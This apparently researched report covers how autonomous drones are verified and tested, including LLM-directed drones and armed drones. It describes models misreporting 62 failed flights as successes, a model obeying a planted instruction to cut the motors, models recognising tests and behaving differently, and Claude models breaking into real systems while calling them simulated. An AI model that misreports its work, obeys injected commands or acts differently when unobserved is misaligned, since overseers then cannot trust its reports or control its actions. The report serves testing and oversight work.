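A tiny network is enough to show how such proofs work. It has one input, x, which lies between 0 and 2, and two neurons. The first produces x. The second produces x − 1, or 0 if x − 1 is negative. The network subtracts the second result from the first, and the task is to prove that its output never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would leave gaps between them, so a verification program works with ranges:

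| Range of x | First neuron, at most | Second neuron, at least | Output, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The bound for the whole range is too loose because it combines the first neuron's result at x = 2 with the second neuron's result at x = 0. Splitting the range into 0 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 tightens the bound. The output can't exceed 1.5 in any of these pieces, and together they cover every possible x, which completes the proof. In a large network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, so most of the work in verification programs goes into finding tighter bounds with fewer splits.

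Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition, which had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The largest network in the 2026 problems had 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but its inclusion doesn't mean that any program solved that problem. Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build the second-placed program in two months.

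Proofs about image networks also tend to cover much less than those about ACAS Xu. A typical one shows that small changes to the pixels of one picture can't change the network's answer.

Verification programs can have faults. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Many of the programs also treat numbers as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. A property proved by a very small margin may therefore not hold on the drone, so a company should prove a slightly stricter property than it needs.

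The 2026 competition introduced a notation that can describe two networks at once. A company could use it to state that an updated network gives the same advice as the old one throughout a given range of inputs. A proof of that statement would be much stronger evidence for counting the old network's flight hours toward the updated one than a general belief that the update is no worse.

### Why the proof stops at the camera

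The ACAS Xu property concerns the five numbers the network receives. If a sensor reports an aircraft as 5 kilometres away when it is 500 metres away, the network may output "clear of conflict" without violating the property. The drone may then hit the aircraft even though the proof is correct.

When a drone relies on a camera, the property to be proved is hard even to write down. The rule "never choose a landing site with a person on it" would require a formula for every arrangement of pixels that shows a person. Nobody can write that formula, which is why companies train networks to recognise people. Researchers therefore start from labelled pictures and prove that the network's answer stays the same when those pictures change slightly. Such a proof for 10,000 pictures doesn't cover a person under an umbrella if none of the pictures resembles that scene.

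One partial solution is to include a model of the camera in the proof. The 2026 competition includes networks that generate pictures of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verification program then only has to consider five inputs, which control the distance and the surroundings, rather than thousands of pixels. A proof could cover every picture the generator can produce, but a real camera with a wet lens may produce others, so the company would still need to compare the generated pictures with real ones.

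### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some drones could carry a detector that raises an alarm when a picture differs too much from those used in training. The simplest kind treats low confidence from the drone's neural network as a sign that the picture is unfamiliar. Others measure how far the picture is from the training pictures. Either way, the designer has to choose a threshold, and one that misses fewer unfamiliar pictures will raise more false alarms.

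In 2018, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested detectors for unfamiliar pictures on a network that had learned to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles in small photographs. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar pictures caused a false alarm. The simple confidence method missed 34.7% of pictures from a different collection, while their improved method missed 4.3%. These figures apply to those two collections, and a detector for landing sites would need its own test.

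Even the better result would be awkward for a delivery company. Suppose its drones make 10,000 deliveries a day, check one picture before each descent and meet something unfamiliar ten times. The detector would catch nine or ten of these but also raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. If each alarm cancelled the delivery, about 500 customers a day would needlessly go without their parcels. If each alarm went to a human monitor, that person would soon expect alarms to be false. A threshold that allowed only ten false alarms a day would be more practical, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar scenes.

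A detector of this kind can also miss a dangerous scene that looks familiar. On the drone that had learned to land on flat green surfaces, it might not flag a sports field, even with players on it. To test for this, a company could leave one kind of scene out of the training pictures and measure how often the detector flags it. By the rule of three, showing that it misses fewer than 5% takes about 60 such scenes in a row without a miss, and the result would apply only to that kind of scene.

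Young and colleagues' fence had no false alarms or missed crossings because a position is either inside a boundary or outside it. "Unfamiliar" has no such clear-cut definition, so detectors that rely on it are better treated as an extra precaution than as the basis of a safety case.

### When the checker shares the fault

A checker that relies on a faulty sensor can make the same mistake as the software it checks. A checker using the lidar that failed at Pendleton would also have registered the drones as on the ground. If a GPS fault puts the drone's estimated position off by 60 metres, a switch to the fallback 50 metres from the fence may come too late. The shortcut that replaced 3 million test hours with a few thousand would also fail, because one fault could both send the drone towards the fence and disable the fallback.

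Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) say that runtime assurance, to be useful, must among other conditions be independent of the system it observes. Young and colleagues therefore gave their fence a second source of position data, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground that doesn't rely on GPS. The fence would need such a network around every delivery area, which adds to the cost.

The input manager can catch some faults with fewer resources by checking whether the readings make physical sense. If the GPS position jumps 60 metres in a second but the accelerometers register no matching movement, at least one of the sensors is wrong. A slow drift is harder to catch this way. When two position sources disagree, the checker can use whichever puts the drone closer to the fence, though this causes some needless stops.

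A second sensor adds much less protection if one cause can disable both. Suppose each sensor fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of failures affect both sensors, they fail together about once in a million hours. Looking for shared causes, such as dust or a single power supply, may therefore help more than buying better sensors. The team that worked on the mine-inspection drone described by Farrell and colleagues included a search for such causes, called a dependent failure analysis, in its work.

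### When the fallback is dangerous

Landing is a common fallback, but it can put people at risk. Ancel and colleagues describe a flight in which the drone was above a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings. The system received recommendations both to hover and to land immediately, and it selected landing because that had the higher priority. If the crowd had been real, the drone would have started to descend towards it.

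The choice makes sense if the drone is about to fall. But nothing was wrong with the drone in these tests, which used a constant simulated wind to keep the estimated risk of losing control high. Flying on for a few seconds until it had passed the crowd would probably have been safer.

The ASTM standard requires a priority scheme when there are several fallbacks, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. That is better than a fixed order because the risk of landing depends on what is below. The 200-second battery limit is a good example. At 20 m/s, a drone can fly 4 kilometres in that time, so it usually doesn't need to land right where it is. A company could use stages instead:

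- With 200 seconds left, the drone flies to the nearest prepared landing site.
- With 30 seconds left, it lands in the clearest place within reach.
- If it no longer responds to commands, a separate device cuts the motors and opens a parachute.

A fallback also mustn't depend on whatever has just failed. NASA's system allowed the drone to hover or fly to an assigned landing place only if its navigation was working, but allowed an immediate landing at any time. But all these fallbacks used the same autopilot, and Ancel and colleagues note that a full version would need an independent controller in case the autopilot lost control of the drone.

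A person can be the fallback if they can take over quickly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes test jets in which a separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds its limits. Someone watching dozens of delivery drones from another state is much less able to take over quickly.

The company has to test each fallback it adds, and also the software that chooses between them. A few fallbacks that cover different failures are therefore likely to be better than many similar ones.

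### Limits that leave out the purpose

Limits on position and speed don't restrict the purpose of a flight. A drone can stay inside its geofence and keep its distance from every obstacle while filming someone through a bedroom window.

On-board devices can enforce the earlier requirements about delivery addresses and camera use. A lock on the winch could release a package only within 5 metres of the address on the order, and a switch could keep the camera off except during descent. Both rules are simple enough to check on board, and it may be possible to prove that the drone follows them. The lock would prevent deliveries to the wrong house, but the drone could still deliver something harmful to the correct address. Checks on plans written by language models have the same limitation across a wider range of tasks, since a plan can pass every check and still cause harm.

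Limits also can't replace a pilot's judgement. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, used PVS to analyse rules for choosing a helicopter landing zone, such as rejecting any zone where the wind exceeds the limit. Costello also analysed flight tests of an existing autonomous landing system, which completed the task in controlled conditions but failed in situations its designers had not anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. A checker could have enforced the wind limit then, but it could not have worked out what to do instead.

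## Drones directed by language models

The drones described so far carry out tasks that engineers defined in advance. With some newer systems, an operator can type "fly to the nearest hospital and come back" and leave the steps to a large language model, which is software trained on a great deal of text to produce text. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. Either kind of model turns the request into a plan, a program or a series of commands, which an ordinary autopilot carries out.

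Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, describe a system called DroneServer that works one command at a time. The hospital request goes like this:

1. Software on the ground sends the model the request and a list of 98 "tools", which are commands and queries it can use.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a query to a map service for the nearest hospital.
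3. The software runs the call and returns the result, in this case a position.
4. The model calls for take-off, then for a flight to that position, and checks the drone's progress with further calls.
5. The loop ends when the model declares the mission finished.

A language model typically takes 0.6 to 3.1 seconds to reply, depending on the model, while the autopilot corrects the drone's attitude hundreds of times a second. The language model therefore works in the outermost control loop and does some of the navigation, but has no part in keeping the aircraft stable. Eleven models flew the hospital mission in simulation and succeeded in 37 of 51 trials.

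In other systems, the model writes a whole program before take-off or plans the complete flight path. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) warns that a model planning the path must account for what the aircraft can do, since a fixed-wing drone would crash if it tried to take off vertically.

### Why the verification problem grows

A parcel company can describe its drones' task in a sentence and test that task thoroughly. When a language model directs the drone, the task can be any sentence an operator might type, so nobody can list the tasks, let alone cover them in pairs. "Check the roof" could mean flying over it, hovering beside it or landing on it. Restricting the model to a list of tools still leaves a very large number of cases to test, because 98 tools allow about 9 billion different sequences of five calls, not counting the choice of positions and heights.

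The same request can also produce different flights. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may issue different commands when given identical inputs. Ramos Silva and Burke repeated 17 simulated flights that had passed, and only 14 passed again. They flew most missions five times with each model, but five passes out of five are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45% (95% upper bound).

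An operator can change the model without changing the aircraft. Most of the models that flew with DroneServer run in their providers' data centres, and an operator can switch providers by changing one small piece of software. On six routine missions, the eleven models' success rates ranged from 76% to 100% with one autopilot program and from 60% to 100% with another. A single setting can matter as much as the choice of model. When the text that one model was reading contained an instruction to cut the motors, planted by the researchers, the model followed the instruction in all ten trials with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and in none with it on. An assessor should therefore treat a new model or setting as new decision-making software and give little weight to flights made with the old one.

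Iannoli and colleagues had six language models direct simulated swarms of drones. Without extra support, the models were unreliable even at simple tasks. Planning tools and automatic reminders during the mission helped considerably. Those models were weaker than today's, but the finding explains why researchers have concentrated on the software around the model.

### Checking a program before take-off

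Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, check programs that a language model has written before a real drone runs them:

1. Software checks that the program is valid code and calls only commands that the drone has.
2. A language model compares the program with the request and looks for missing parts, such as the return to base.
3. A simulator flies the program.
4. For a simple route, software compares the flight with a reference path. For a more complex mission, a language model reads the flight log and a written description of the surroundings, and judges whether the flight did what the operator asked.
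5. If the program fails a check, the model that wrote it receives a diagnosis and tries again. After 15 attempts, a person takes over.

These checks raised the number of completed navigation tasks from 11 to 19 out of 20. On five harder kinds of mission, including deliveries, farm surveys and searches, successful runs rose from 17 to 44 out of 50. When the researchers left out the simulated flight and used only the code checks, delivery programs flew into a building in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 293 programs written for the harder missions, 151 passed the code checks but only 48 met all the criteria.

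The language model that judges the flight logs is the weak part. Experts rejected 12 of a sample of 15 logs, and the model passed three of those 12. With so few logs, the true rate of wrong passes could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Retries make a wrong pass more likely. If the judge passes a quarter of bad flights and the generator writes four bad programs in a row, the judge has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of passing at least one. AeroEval counts a run as successful once both stages accept a program, so some of the 44 successes may be flights that an expert would have rejected.

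By default, the same model, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, also wrote and judged the programs. Astu and colleagues acknowledge that it may repeat its own mistakes. A newer model would probably judge better, but some of the judging doesn't need a language model. Whether a path passes through a building is a question of geometry, which ordinary software could answer by calculating the robustness margin. The software would still miss a crane that isn't in the description of the surroundings.

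Before a real flight, an expert reviews the accepted program. This review is hard because every program has already passed the automatic checks. People who receive mostly good programs may stop reading them closely, as participants in the flight-simulator experiment did with the gauges. Astu and colleagues flew each of three missions once, with a small drone in an open field, and all three flights succeeded.

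### Checking each command in flight

DroneServer treats the language model as an "untrusted commander". Before a command reaches the aircraft, ordinary software checks it against limits on height, speed and position, including a geofence. This is a form of runtime assurance, although DroneServer mostly refuses commands that fail these checks rather than switching to a fallback.

Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,010 simulated flights and 27 real ones. In 110 of the simulated trials, the request was to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the geofence. The models did not issue that command in 48 of these trials, and the server blocked it in the other 62. In a similar system without a geofence, the drone left its permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

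A safeguard that depended on the model did worse. Before a dangerous action such as cutting the motors, the server asks the model for confirmation, and no person sees the request. Some models that were following a planted instruction confirmed the action. The researchers recommend a button that only the operator can press, but they have not yet built it.

The checks also can't establish that the drone completed its mission. Of 124 failed flights, the model reported 62 to the operator as successes. One closing message said the mission was complete and gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point. In 28 of the 62 cases, a message from the server contributed to the error. Often this was the word "success", which meant only that the autopilot had accepted a command. A monitor who relied on the model's summaries would have missed half of the failures, so the monitor's screen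 should show mission status based on the flight data.

The success rates depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the requirements. One mission asked the drone to hover for about ten seconds, but the original pass mark did not include the hover. Under that mark, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the routine missions with the first autopilot. Requiring the hover to last between 8 and 12 seconds reduced that number to one. A model has no clock and can wait only by making more tool calls, so hovers lasted from 1 to 27 seconds. The rates are also somewhat too high because the researchers replaced some failed trials with new flights but never replaced a successful one.

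The real flights took place in a netted cage about 6 metres across, with a height limit of 3 metres and a speed limit of 2 metres per second. The drones passed 25 of 27 trials. A safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors without going through the model, but wasn't asked to approve any commands. That arrangement suits one small drone in a cage, but over a street, cutting the motors would itself be dangerous, and a remote monitor might not notice a problem in time.

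Ramos Silva and Burke also had a fixed script fly the routine and safety missions. It passed them all, faster than the models and with exact timing, so a company whose drones repeat one kind of delivery has little reason to put a language model in charge of the flight. The case for a model is stronger when the task isn't known in advance, as in a search for a missing person. Even then, according to Ramos Silva and Burke, draft EASA guidance would allow a large general-purpose model only where its errors could reduce safety slightly at most. The safety case would have to rest on the checks beneath the model.

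### Checking the reason for a search

A drone can stay within its geofences and still spend an hour searching the wrong hillside. In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) check whether a model's decision fits the other evidence. In their system for finding missing people, a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a pair of glasses on a rock. A model describes the clue, assesses whether it belongs to the missing person, and proposes areas to search next.

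A separate program, which uses no language model, estimates how likely the person is to be in each part of the map:

*likelihood = reachability × affinity*

Reachability depends on how far the person could have walked since the last sighting, given the terrain and their age. Affinity reflects how much lost people tend to follow features such as trails and shorelines. Suppose a stretch of trail has a reachability of 0.8 and an affinity of 0.5, so their product is 0.4. A trail of the same size and affinity across a river has a reachability of 0.1, so its product is 0.05. If the near trail is the best option and the model proposes the one across the river, the proposal scores one-eighth of the best.

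The program accepts the plan if this ratio and the area's rank among all the options are both high enough. If only one clears a lower threshold, the program alerts the operator, and if neither does, it rejects the plan. The thresholds loosen when the probabilities are spread evenly, because the estimate is then a poor guide. Another check rejects plans that would take too much time or battery power.

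The researchers ran 350 tests based on ten search missions, five of them adapted from real ones. The model discarded every irrelevant clue but missed 3 of 50 relevant ones. In one mission, it failed to recognise that campfire smoke was significant. The independent estimate doesn't check those early judgements, though the operator can review the discarded clues.

When the clue lay near the expected search area, the program accepted 53% of the plans, sent 43% to the operator and rejected 5%. For more distant clues, it accepted 26%, sent 30% to the operator and rejected 44%. The program responds to distance, but these figures don't measure whether it rejects the right plans. A distant clue can be the right one to follow, for example if a missing hiker accepted a lift. Measuring the program's accuracy would require missions in which the person's location is known.

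Those results came from estimates that ignored the new clue. When the researchers updated the probabilities to include it, the program accepted more plans. The update makes sense for a genuine clue, but it makes the check less independent of the model, because it happens only when the model has judged the clue relevant. If the model mistakes someone else's hat for the missing person's, the same mistake produces the bad plan and raises the estimate used to check it.

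The operator reviews the borderline plans while the drone continues its current search. If each drone finds a clue every ten minutes, 43% of the plans need review, and each review takes a minute, then each drone takes up about 4.3% of the operator's time. By the earlier workload formula, one person could supervise about 16 drones, or fewer if clues arrive together. The researchers have not yet tested the system in the field.

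### Harmless requests in hazardous scenes

None of these three studies tested whether a model notices when the scene in front of the drone makes an ordinary request dangerous to people. The closest evidence comes from a simulated robot arm. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six vision-language models eleven tasks in which the scene made an otherwise harmless instruction dangerous. One was to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free space was a child's toy box.

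The models chose the harmful action in 14% of cases when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when controlling the simulated arm. Three models with publicly available weights accounted for the whole increase, and the rate for one of them rose from 2% to 80%. The other three showed no measurable change. In 73% of the harmful cases, the model's output mentioned the hazard before the action, so better cameras would not have prevented most of them.

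A drone company that chose a model based on written safety tests could badly misjudge the model's safety. The company needs to test the model with the tools and the kind of camera images it will use in flight.

### Consistency across repeats and variants

The best current models rarely make simple mistakes, but a drone has to avoid them on every flight. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

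The best model's errors clustered on a few questions, which it tended to get wrong every time, and this pattern matters for test design. The model was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of the groups (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92%. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any error had errors on just one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

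Repeating one request many times is a poor way to find faults that depend on the wording or the scene. A tester could run "land beside the red car" a hundred times without a failure and never learn that the model fails when the car is blue. It would be better to write several versions of each request and scene, fly each version a few times, and count a request as passed only if every flight succeeds. With 50 requests, four versions of each and four flights per version, this would take 800 simulated flights, or 40 hours at three minutes per flight.

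About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring problem, which is discouraging for a drone that has to notice a person half hidden by a tree. More reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. For one model, raising reasoning effort from low to high improved the score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision.

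These figures aren't failure rates for drones, because Kelly and colleagues used still pictures and kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly.

### When a model can recognise a test

All of this testing assumes that the model behaves in service as it did in the tests. That assumption can fail if the model can tell the two apart. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, a its failure rate in those tests, and b its failure rate in the rest. The testers will measure:

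*measured failure rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b*

Suppose the model recognises 90% of tests as tests and fails in one in 10,000 of those, but fails in one in 100 of the rest. The testers will measure about one failure in 900 flights. In service, where nothing looks like a test, the rate will be one in 100. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, if a model takes risks in a simulator because nothing there can get hurt.

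Models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models with public weights internally represent test prompts and real ones differently. Neither result shows that a model will act on the difference.

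Some evidence about behaviour comes from accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

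Anthropic then recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake. This could mean that a model behaves worse when it takes its surroundings for a test, or that the model was making excuses. When Anthropic reran parts of the original incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic is cautious about the results because the recreated surroundings really were simulated. It had not anticipated the incidents from its tests before release.

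This evidence comes from software agents instructed to attack a target in exercises, so it doesn't establish that a model directing a drone would behave differently in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines a separate incident, also concerns software agents. It warns that simulated tests can overstate misbehaviour if a model treats them as unreal, and understate it if the model recognises them as tests of its conduct.

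No published study appears to have measured whether a language model directing a drone reasons differently in simulation and in real flight. *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025) assumes that it reasons the same way in both. Its drone completed a task in 9 of 10 simulated trials and 7 of 10 real ones, and the paper attributes some of the real failures to inaccurate flight control and object detection. Ten trials of each kind are too few to reveal a change in the model's decisions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by language models, found that most results for models that write robot code come from simulation alone.

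Some evidence suggests that language models also suspect they are being tested when the task is physical. In early versions of Alt's robot-arm tests, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary jobs before the hazard. A model directing a drone may recognise a simulator from height readings without noise or wind that never gusts.

More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models showed signs of knowing they were being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in conventional tests of their conduct as in real use. In tests that imitated real use, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. A drone company could similarly feed the model requests, pictures and flight data recorded on real flights, and log its commands without sending them to an aircraft.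 This works only until the model's commands differ from those on the original flight, because the recording can't show what the new commands would have led to.

The company could also measure the effect directly by running the same missions in two versions of the simulator, one with obvious signs of a simulation and one with realistic noise and data, and comparing the failure rates. It would need about 370 flights in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6%. If the rates differed, the company would know that its simulated record was a poor guide to behaviour in service. If they matched, the model might still be recognising both versions as tests, so the company would also need some real flights.

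## Testing armed drones against an opponent

The test methods described so far assume that nobody is trying to make the drone fail. In a war, an opponent looks for the conditions a drone handles worst and creates them.

Suppose a recognition program picks the wrong object in 2% of ordinary scenes and in 60% of scenes that contain a certain decoy. If the decoy appears in 1% of all scenes, the overall error rate is about 2.6%. If the opponent notices that the decoy works and puts it in half of all scenes, the error rate rises to 31% with the same software. Reweighting past results to match a new mix of conditions doesn't solve this, because the opponent decides the mix.

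### Jamming, decoys and adaptation

Jamming overwhelms radio signals with noise and can block the drone's link to its human monitor, its GPS signal or both. Arab News' *Ukrainian drone pilots turn a military exercise in Sweden* mentions Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming sent off course into NATO territory.

Jammers are usually near whatever they protect, and a drone often loses its line of sight to the operator as it descends. The radio link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds of an attack, when the monitor has the final chance to stop it. Many drones in Ukraine avoid this problem by communicating through an optical fibre that unwinds behind them, which radio jammers cannot affect. The fibre keeps a person in charge, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

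Deception is harder to test than the loss of a communications link. Testers can cut a link whenever they like, but they have to think of a deception before they can test it. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that wooden copies of Ukrainian rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that Russia's practice of laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers made it hard for many image-recognition programs to identify them as aircraft.

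People can find inventive ways to evade detection software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect a squad of US Marines. The Marines then tried to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. Civilians carrying a mattress out of a damaged house might differ just as much from what such software was trained on, without meaning to deceive anyone.

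Opponents also learn quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that a GPS-guided artillery shell hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the figure was 6%.

Test results become outdated quickly when an opponent keeps changing its countermeasures. By the rule of three, showing that a drone fails less than 1% of the time against one countermeasure takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 15 days at 20 trials a day. If the opponent changes countermeasures every six weeks, the result applies for less than four weeks, even if the testers obtain the new countermeasure on the day it first appears.

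Testers should count countermeasures as well as flights, because 300 flights against one decoy show little about how the drone would respond to a different one. A better measure is how the drone behaves the first time it meets a trick that a separate team invented and its developers haven't seen. If 30 such tricks caused no wrongful attack, the next could still have up to a 10% chance of causing one, and that limit holds only if the test team was as resourceful as the real opponent.

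### A strike that loses its link

In January 2026, a single operator in Florida assigned targets to three armed drones and authorised the attacks. The drones then flew to their targets and hit them without further help, according to *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, an Inside Unmanned Systems article based on an announcement by the drones' maker, Auterion. Three hits in three attempts are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%. A test range also leaves out much of what can change between a person's approval and the explosion.

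Suppose an operator approves an attack on a military lorry that a drone is filming from 1.2 kilometres away. At 30 metres per second, the drone will take 40 seconds to reach it. Jamming cuts the link after five. In the remaining 35 seconds, someone on foot can walk about 50 metres and a lorry at 40 kilometres per hour can travel nearly 400. The software still has to decide:

- whether the link has gone for good or will return in a moment
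- where the drone is, if the jamming also blocks GPS
- which vehicle is the approved lorry, if it has just passed behind a house
- whether the lorry is still a lawful target, or its crew is now surrendering
- whether a civilian has come too close
- whether the approval is still valid
- where to take a live warhead if it calls off the attack

Some of these decisions are easy to automate. For example, a small on-board checker can use a clock to enforce an approval's time limit. Testers can measure how often the software confuses two similar lorries. Recognising a surrender or a bystander is much harder, and an opponent's camouflage may affect the camera the drone needs to do it.

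The designer also has to choose what the drone does by default when the link fails. If it calls off the attack, an opponent can always stop it by jamming the link. If it carries on, the operator can no longer stop a mistaken attack. One compromise is to keep an approval valid for ten seconds after the link fails. The drone would then call off this attack, because it was still more than a kilometre from the target, but would complete one from 300 metres away. A person could walk only about 14 metres in ten seconds, so the scene would probably still resemble the one the operator approved.

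### Two drones that chose their own targets

With some newer drones, the operator doesn't approve the particular target. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes a January 2026 test at a snow-covered range in Sweden. A small BAE Systems drone with software from the Swedish company Scaleout detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that people had set the mission and its limits, and that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person.

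The test shows that a small drone can do all this with its own computer. It is weak evidence about behaviour under attack, because the radio link worked throughout and a pilot stood by, though the pilot never had to intervene. One success is consistent with almost any failure rate below 95%. The target, an armoured engineering vehicle, can look rather like a civilian excavator, so the testers could make the test harder by putting both in the area and checking which one the software ranks higher. They should also repeat the test without snow, because snow makes a dark vehicle stand out.

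Geographic limits on where a drone may attack work best when only one kind of object in the area could match its target description. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, so testers have far fewer confusing cases to cover than with a drone that identifies targets by camera.

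A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had a much less distinctive target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian investigators believe the drone's operators directed it to a petrol station, where software was to find the final target. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone could recognise propane tanks, among other things, and steer towards them. It hit a wall instead.

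The account depends on the investigators' analysis of the wreckage. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed one of its small computers, but said the computer has many uses. If the investigators are right, people decided before take-off that the drone should target a propane tank at a petrol station. Better recognition would not have made that attack safe, because a drone that correctly finds the tank still endangers everyone nearby.

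*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could still read the object-recognition code in the drone's unencrypted software. They also recovered data from drones that had failed to explode. A defender who knows which objects the software is meant to recognise can cover them or build imitations, so each lost drone may help the defender defeat the rest.

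### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A person in charge of software may not catch its mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based missile system, but its crews, like drone monitors, supervised software, which classified each radar track.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the battery crew's display identified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

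The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, the battery had poor communications with its headquarters, and its crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Their training hadn't covered how to identify false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

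On 2 April, another battery's display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how a commander responded by ordering the launchers to be made ready. The commander did not intend to approve an attack, but the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to fire. The missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the identification of friendly aircraft, the poor sharing of information between units and the system's largely automatic operation, and called for more human oversight. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past more than 60 Patriot units, giving the system millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft.

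Two errors in, say, two million radar tracks is an error rate of one in a million. But enemy missiles were rare. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, counted only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so the two errors, both against friendly aircraft, made up 18% of them. An assessor who saw only the error rate per radar track would have thought the system extremely safe.

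Hawley also wrote that tests before the war had exposed problems with how Patriot classified tracks, but neither the software updates nor the training had dealt with them adequately. The crews paid attention and responded in time, but they had no independent evidence that the display was wrong, and nobody had taught them when to doubt it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is a Pentagon directive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original version of 2012. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text appears to be public, so the requirements below come from the 2023 version:

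- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Developers must verify the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures.
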